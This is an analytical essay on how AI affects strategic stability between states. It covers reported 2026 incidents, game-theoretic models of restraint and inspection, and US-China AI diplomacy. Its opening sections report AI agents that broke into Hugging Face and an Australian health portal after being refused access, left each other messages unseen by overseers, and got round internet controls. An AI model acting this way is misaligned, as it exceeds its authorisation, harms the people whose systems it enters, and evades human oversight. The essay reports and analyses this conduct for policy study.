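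Australia's response was angry but mild. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable, but his deputy, Richard Marles, described its impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government expressed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Australia therefore treated the breach as a company's act. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence agency, had likewise described the Hugging Face intrusion as "testing conducted by OpenAI".

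Australia is an American ally and already had OpenAI's explanation when it found the breach. A rival state that found the same traces on its own would have seen that an American agent, built by a company with Pentagon funding, had been refused access to government files and had then broken in to get them. China's interpretation of AlphaGo suggests that such a state would at least suspect the US government. American views of Chinese companies suggest the same, since Washington would probably be slow to accept that a Chinese company's agent had entered an American health system by mistake.

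Finding no damage would tell a rival little about whether an incident was deliberate. Suppose the rival initially thinks a deliberate operation and an accident are equally likely. If accidents do no damage nine times in ten and spying does none eight times in ten, finding no damage lowers the chance of a deliberate operation only from 50 to 47 per cent. An American denial wouldn't help much either, because the US government would issue one in both cases. It might also not know what had happened. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face incident and nearly eight weeks to record the Medicare breach, compared with thirteen days for the entire Cuban missile crisis.

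Detailed evidence is more persuasive. OpenAI published the agents' messages and some of their written reasoning, including one agent's remark that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". A state running a covert operation would be unlikely to release 37 pages about its own failures. But OpenAI did not release them until six weeks after the break-in. It also asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the Medicare breach and the weeks in which the agents first got onto the internet.

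OpenAI wasn't a unitary actor either. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings. Even an honest developer in that position can't give a foreign government a reliable assurance about its agents.

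These accidents also make deliberate attacks easier to deny. A state caught probing a rival's networks with an AI agent could now blame a test that went wrong, an excuse that would not have been plausible before 2026.

### Pauses, pledges and an accord

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the internal model mainly responsible. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that it also paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

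These pauses show that a leading developer will give up some speed after a scare. They were short compared with the average lag of Chinese models, and each company could end its own pause at any time. The Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI had gone further by the 25th and paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round its internet controls. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

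Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile called for a more general slowdown. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could accept without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, though his company had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

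Evaluators inside a company could have noticed the agents' messages in May. Their presence would also give competitors some reason to believe a company that claimed to have slowed down. It is less clear that the evaluators would reassure Beijing, which would have to trust people an American company had let in.

The US government has mostly left the companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force",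 according to Gizmodo.

The accord looks to Americans like a government declining to regulate, but foreign observers could see the ceremony as the president and the country's six most important AI companies agreeing on a common policy, with an intelligence chief soon put in charge. A Chinese analyst who already thinks the companies serve the state would take this as further evidence, even though the accord gives Washington no new power over them.

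### States without frontier compute

Most governments can neither build frontier AI nor stop others from building it. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* describes a country whose citizens may have AI but whose government has no leverage over how companies build it, the terms on which people can use it, or whether a supplier can cut it off. The essay borrows the scholar Susan Strange's term "structural power", which means the ability to set the framework in which others must act, rather than to make them do a particular thing.

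American allies have long depended on the United States for nuclear protection, and some thirty countries still do. They have always worried that the Americans might not risk their own cities to defend them. In 1961, a year after France tested its own bomb, Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris.

Unlike a nuclear guarantee, which can succeed for decades without anyone using a weapon, an AI service has to work every day, so a supplier can apply pressure gradually. Governments also sign security treaties with other governments, but a company can change its terms of service on its own, and its government can order it to stop serving a country. An ally that hosts the hardware may also become a target, as the Emirates and Bahrain did when Iran bombed Amazon's data centres. Australia wants to attract large AI training centres, according to MLex's *Australian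 prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). These would bring investment and perhaps some leverage, but also the risk of attack.

A state could build its own computing capacity, but it would have to keep expanding it. One per cent of the world's AI compute was about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the world's stock triples each year, a country that wants to keep a 1 per cent share has to add 400,000 in the first year and 1.2 million in the second. It may not need to keep that share, however. Stanford REAP, a Stanford University research programme, distinguishes tasks for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need the frontier. Running a tax office probably requires only good-enough AI, while defending a power grid against the best AI hackers may require frontier AI.

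Building domestic capability can also provoke the cut-off it is meant to guard against. Xiao argues elsewhere in the dissertation that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, rather than when it is greatest. One of Xiao's examples is the American controls on chip exports, which came as China approached technological independence. A small country that relies on American chips might therefore be safest while it is still obviously dependent, and most exposed shortly before it can manage without them.

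Pooling compute would reduce the cost. Ten countries that each had half a per cent of the world's compute would together have about as much as Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025. But someone would have to decide what to train and who gets the chips in an emergency, and whichever country housed the chips could seize them. Ten governments sharing a data centre are even less of a unitary actor than one government and its companies.

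Many states will instead align with a supplier, or try to avoid choosing one. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese political economist Di Dongsheng calls for Beijing to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Such competition gives smaller states some room to bargain. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds three strategies in South Korea, Singapore and India: delaying a commitment, aligning on some issues but not others, and acting as go-betweens on rules and standards. Hedging becomes harder if suppliers demand exclusivity, which they are more likely to do in a crisis.

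Open-weight models reduce this dependence, because nobody can withdraw a model that a country already runs on its own machines. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it first asked frontier models hosted by their developers to analyse the intruder's commands, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim's requests from a hacker's. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models, but a government under attack might not want to wait for a foreign company's permission.

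How much this helps depends on whether open models stay close to the frontier. They were only months behind in 2025, but developers can stop releasing them, and a self-improving system might pull far ahead. If that happens, Stanford REAP expects an American-led system to give the United States unprecedented international leverage.

Some states without frontier models have leverage. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Either step would hurt the leading developers, but slowly, because their installed chips would keep working. Australia controls no such bottleneck. The Medicare breach has strengthened its government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age, but the government would find it hard to enforce that law inside an American laboratory.

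## What could keep an unequal AI balance stable?

A state with a large AI lead can try to make the imbalance less dangerous without giving up the lead. It could promise not to abuse its advantage, make an attack on its AI industry pointless, or let rivals check what it is building. If that isn't enough, it could share the technology. These measures address different causes of war, and each has drawbacks.

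| Cause of danger | Remedy | What the leader gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The leader could break its promises later | Credible restraint | Freedom to use its advantage |
| An attack might achieve something | Resilience | Money and some efficiency |
| Rivals don't know what the leader has | Inspection and talks | Secrecy |
| One side is much stronger | Parity or joint development | The lead itself |

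### Promises that cost something to break

A bare promise of restraint is worth little, because a leader that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same one. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that might make the promise believable, even from a leader with a decisive strategic advantage:

- **Tying hands.** The leader pays only if it breaks its word, as when a president makes a public vow and would lose face by abandoning it.
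- **Sunk costs.** The leader pays at once, whatever it does later.
- **Installment costs.** The leader pays later, whatever it does. The upkeep of a foreign military base is an example.
- **Reducible costs.** The leader pays at once but gets the money back if it keeps its promise, as with a deposit.

In their game about tying hands, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader makes a promise and would lose *m* by breaking it. The rival then decides whether to attack, in which case each side loses *c*. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it makes the rival lose *V* and is worth *D* to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. If the leader holds back, both sides get 0.

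Suppose *c* is 0.1, *V* is 0.6 and *D* is 0.5. If a leader loses 0.2 by breaking the promise, an aggressive leader still gains 0.3 overall, so the promise changes nothing. The rival attacks if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the leader is aggressive. If a leader loses at least 0.5 by breaking the promise, even an aggressive leader has nothing to gain from domination, and the rival can safely wait. The rival still doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, because both kinds make the promise.

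The next table shows what an aggressive leader would do once it had the advantage, if each kind of cost were 0.6.

| Kind of cost | Payoff from dominating | Payoff from holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −0.1 | 0 | Holds back |
| Sunk | −0.1 | −0.6 | Dominates |
| Installment | −0.1 | −0.6 | Dominates |
| Reducible | −0.1 | 0 | Holds back |

Sunk and installment costs fail because the leader bears them whatever it does. They also don't reveal good intentions. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 0.1 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 0.6 because it would also gain the chance to dominate.

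### Why power and time weaken a promise

A leading state's promise not to dominate others holds only while the penalty for breaking it exceeds the value of domination, and a growing AI lead could change both. Domination becomes more valuable as AI brings more wealth and military power. The penalty shrinks as other states become less able to punish the leader, and its own voters may not mind if it breaks a promise to an adversary. Suppose domination is worth 0.5 and the penalty is 0.6, so the promise holds. If the value of domination rose to 1 and the penalty fell to 0.3, an aggressive leader would gain 0.7 by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

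Their type shift problem is that intentions can change, which also makes companies' promises unreliable. Elections bring in new people, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change the intentions of those already in office. In the example, the rival can tolerate a risk of one in six, or about 17 per cent. If the chance of such a change is 5 per cent a year, the total risk is 14 per cent after three years and 19 per cent after four, the length of one presidential term.

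The promise may not have to last forever, though, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. If Chinese developers stayed about seven months behind, that period might be short.

Laws can slow a government that decides to abandon restraint. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. The War Powers Consultation Act, a bill introduced in 2014, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so a law with those limits might not cover it.

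### Deposits and locks

The United States could also leave a deposit by housing many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, but the deposit has to be very large, and a state with a decisive advantage might be able to take it back. If the United States had an even chance of recovering a deposit of 0.6, it would expect to lose only 0.3 by breaking its promise, which is too little to outweigh a gain of 0.5. The host could also use the chips as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

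What Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees are more ambitious still, because they would make domination impossible instead of merely less attractive. One type is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. A related idea, automatic degradation, would punish a first strike by cutting the power to the attacker's own military data centres. A loose precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

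Guarantees about AI systems themselves are harder to make. A developer can train a model to refuse to design weapons, but anyone who has the model's weights can easily undo that training. A model that refuses might still help with general research that leads to a weapon, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today.

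They are more hopeful about rivals that aren't sure a decisive advantage is possible or that Washington would abuse one. If a rival put the chance of abuse at 20 per cent, several weak measures that together lowered that estimate to 15 per cent would be enough in the example above.

### Making an attack pointless

A state can make itself more resilient without its rival's trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, however it unfolds. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy, inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

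In the earlier six-year example, delaying the rising state by a year was worth 0.72 to its rival. If spare capacity cut the delay to two months, the delay would be worth only about 0.12, and an attack with an expected loss of 0.3 would no longer make sense.

Most of the cost would come from duplication. A developer that wants to keep working at full capacity after losing two sites needs 67 per cent more chips if it has five sites of equal size, and 25 per cent more if it has ten. For a developer as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025, 25 per cent is more than 400,000 H100-equivalents. The spare chips could do less urgent work in peacetime. But a company that paid for them itself would fall behind competitors that didn't, so the government would probably have to require or subsidise them.

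New defences can look to a rival like preparation for a first strike. Resilience would also undermine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on AI projects staying vulnerable.

Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI and keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it would prepare all of society for AI-related dangers, with stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when systems fail. Mazarr wants any attacker to expect that the victim could still retaliate in many ways.

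This would probably cost much more than protecting data centres, since it also covers power grids and other critical infrastructure. The United States would also have to give up the option of sabotaging a Chinese project, even one it thought might escape human control. And two parts of the plan conflict. Mazarr wants good intelligence on AI programmes, but he also recommends hiding parts of the AI industry. If both countries did this, each would know less about the other's programmes.

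Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment allows one country to dominate. If he is wrong, the promise not to attack would be hardest to keep at such a moment, when attacking would seem most urgent. The case for resilience depends less on this forecast, because resilience also helps against terrorists and AI accidents.

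### What inspectors could verify

A leader could let rivals check whether it was keeping an agreement. Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to know both that the AI systems it is aware of are safe for it and that there are no others. Chip counts and visits to data centres help somewhat in ruling out other systems, but very little in showing that the known ones are safe.

| Claim | Could chip counts and inspections confirm it? |
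|---|---|
| A site holds the chips its owner declared | Yes |
| A country has no more than an agreed number of chips | Roughly, with chipmakers' sales records |
| A data centre is not training a forbidden model | Only with access to its software or records |
| There is no secret AI project | Only if it would need many chips |
| A known model would not help in an attack | No |
| Nobody has found a much better algorithm | No |

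Even chip counts are imprecise. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of compute smuggled into China through 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Anthropic was using at the end of that year. Inspectors with today's information could therefore miss enough chips to supply a frontier developer.

A fixed limit on compute would also allow more capable models as algorithms improved. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, the limit on a training run would have to fall by about 65 per cent a year to keep capability constant.

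Concentration makes both inspection and sabotage easier because a site like Colossus 2 is hard to hide and holds a great deal of compute. A few inspectors there could check much of it at once, but they couldn't determine what a model can do by examining the chips.

Nuclear inspectors could check treaty compliance with physical measurements that have no equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Some researchers try to work out what an AI model is doing from its internal structure, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

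### When inspection helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show a rival what to attack.

Suppose a state gains 0.3 by cheating on an agreement if nobody notices, and loses 0.2 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors must then catch cheating more than 60 per cent of the time to deter it. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 0.1 to the state, and that it would lose 0.5 from a successful attack on its data centres. It can then accept inspections that raise the chance of such an attack by up to 20 percentage points. If inspectors need access that raises the chance by 30 points, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would like one.

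The locations of large data centres are already known, but inspectors might learn how to disable one by seeing which transformer or cooling system it can't run without. They might also see research methods or even gain access to model weights. The leader has more methods worth stealing and the laggard is less able to withstand losing a data centre, so the two sides would probably want different limits on inspectors.

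The neutron detector suggests a way round the problem, because it checked one fact about a missile and revealed little else. An AI equivalent might confirm that a data centre was not running a forbidden type of training without showing what it was running, but developers and governments would both have to trust it.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply similar reasoning to AGI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are closely connected and often look identical. To verify limits on military AI, inspectors would need access to a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Nuclear technology was easier to control because it had a narrow range of uses and its facilities were visible.

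One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI in general. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on distinguishing marks, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems and members might keep others out of profitable markets.

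A cartel suits an industry with so few leading companies. It could help rivals recognise each other's marked military systems in a crisis and avoid some misunderstandings. But a state that planned to break the rules would use an unmarked system, and the model that rivals fear most may be a civilian one that designs weapons on request. The proposal is therefore more useful for preventing mistakes than for stopping a secret bid for superintelligence.

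### A deliberate balance or a secure lead?

If promises and inspections can't make a large lead safe, the leader could reduce it. In Powell's two-year example, the rival would have had no reason to attack if the rising state's chance of winning had grown to 62 per cent instead of 80, so the rising state could have prevented the attack and still kept a smaller advantage.

The leading country has to share things that are hard to take back. It could break a promise to share profits, just as it could break a promise not to attack, but it would struggle to recover chips delivered to another country or models that country has downloaded. Rented computing power is less reassuring because access can be cut off. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November 2026 restricting remote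 access to some advanced chips and servers, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them. Chips with built-in limits might eventually keep any country from pulling too far ahead, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

Supporters of a secure lead can answer that parity makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead over a bitter rival shrinks, and disaster is certain if the two are exactly equal and know it. Shared chips and models could also strengthen a rival's army or reach people neither government trusts.

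Joint development by the two leading countries might avoid both dangers, since they wouldn't have to race each other and neither would be left without the system. But each would have to show the other its methods, and either could copy them and continue alone. They would also have to agree on who could use the system and for what, and rivals able to settle all this might not have been very dangerous to each other anyway.

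The choice between parity and a lead depends on whether accidents or preventive attacks are the larger danger. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that developers lose control of their agents, while no state has yet attacked a rival to stop its AI from advancing. This favours a modest lead for now, provided competition among American companies doesn't stop them from using the lead to be careful. The argument for parity would be stronger if the lead grew to several years or AI began to threaten nuclear forces.

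The US government prefers to stay ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the Americans are ahead but the Chinese are close enough to believe they can catch up. He says this complicates any talks on cooperation.

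### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China nevertheless announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for what they call the technology. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, including systems far less capable than the superintelligence that strategists worry about. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but China has kept its own term.

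| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| After the leaders met on 19 November | Humans should take part in all military decisions that involve AI | AI should always remain under human control |

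The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent gave more detail about what Washington wanted. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether this meeting counted as the exchange promised for that month.

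Accounts of that meeting differ in substance. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had called for closer communication on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, which is a much vaguer commitment. Neither account explains how each side would verify the other's compliance. Perry World House (2026) observes that governments have found it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally renounced one.

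The warning channel is more practical, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. The experts VOA interviewed have different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

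Triolo's standard would have required Washington to report a breach that did little damage, like that of Australia's Medicare portal, while Chan's might not have. Triolo's lower threshold would produce more warnings and perhaps more arguments, but it would cover the ambiguous intrusions that a rival is most likely to mistake for spying.

A government also can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't heard of, and OpenAI itself was slow to recognise what its agents had done. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. He also thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, if the two sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

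The dialogue mainly reduces uncertainty and doesn't stop either government from changing its mind. Patell and Guest classify private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", but they think regular meetings can show whether a rival's aims are changing and give both sides a place to negotiate something stronger. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
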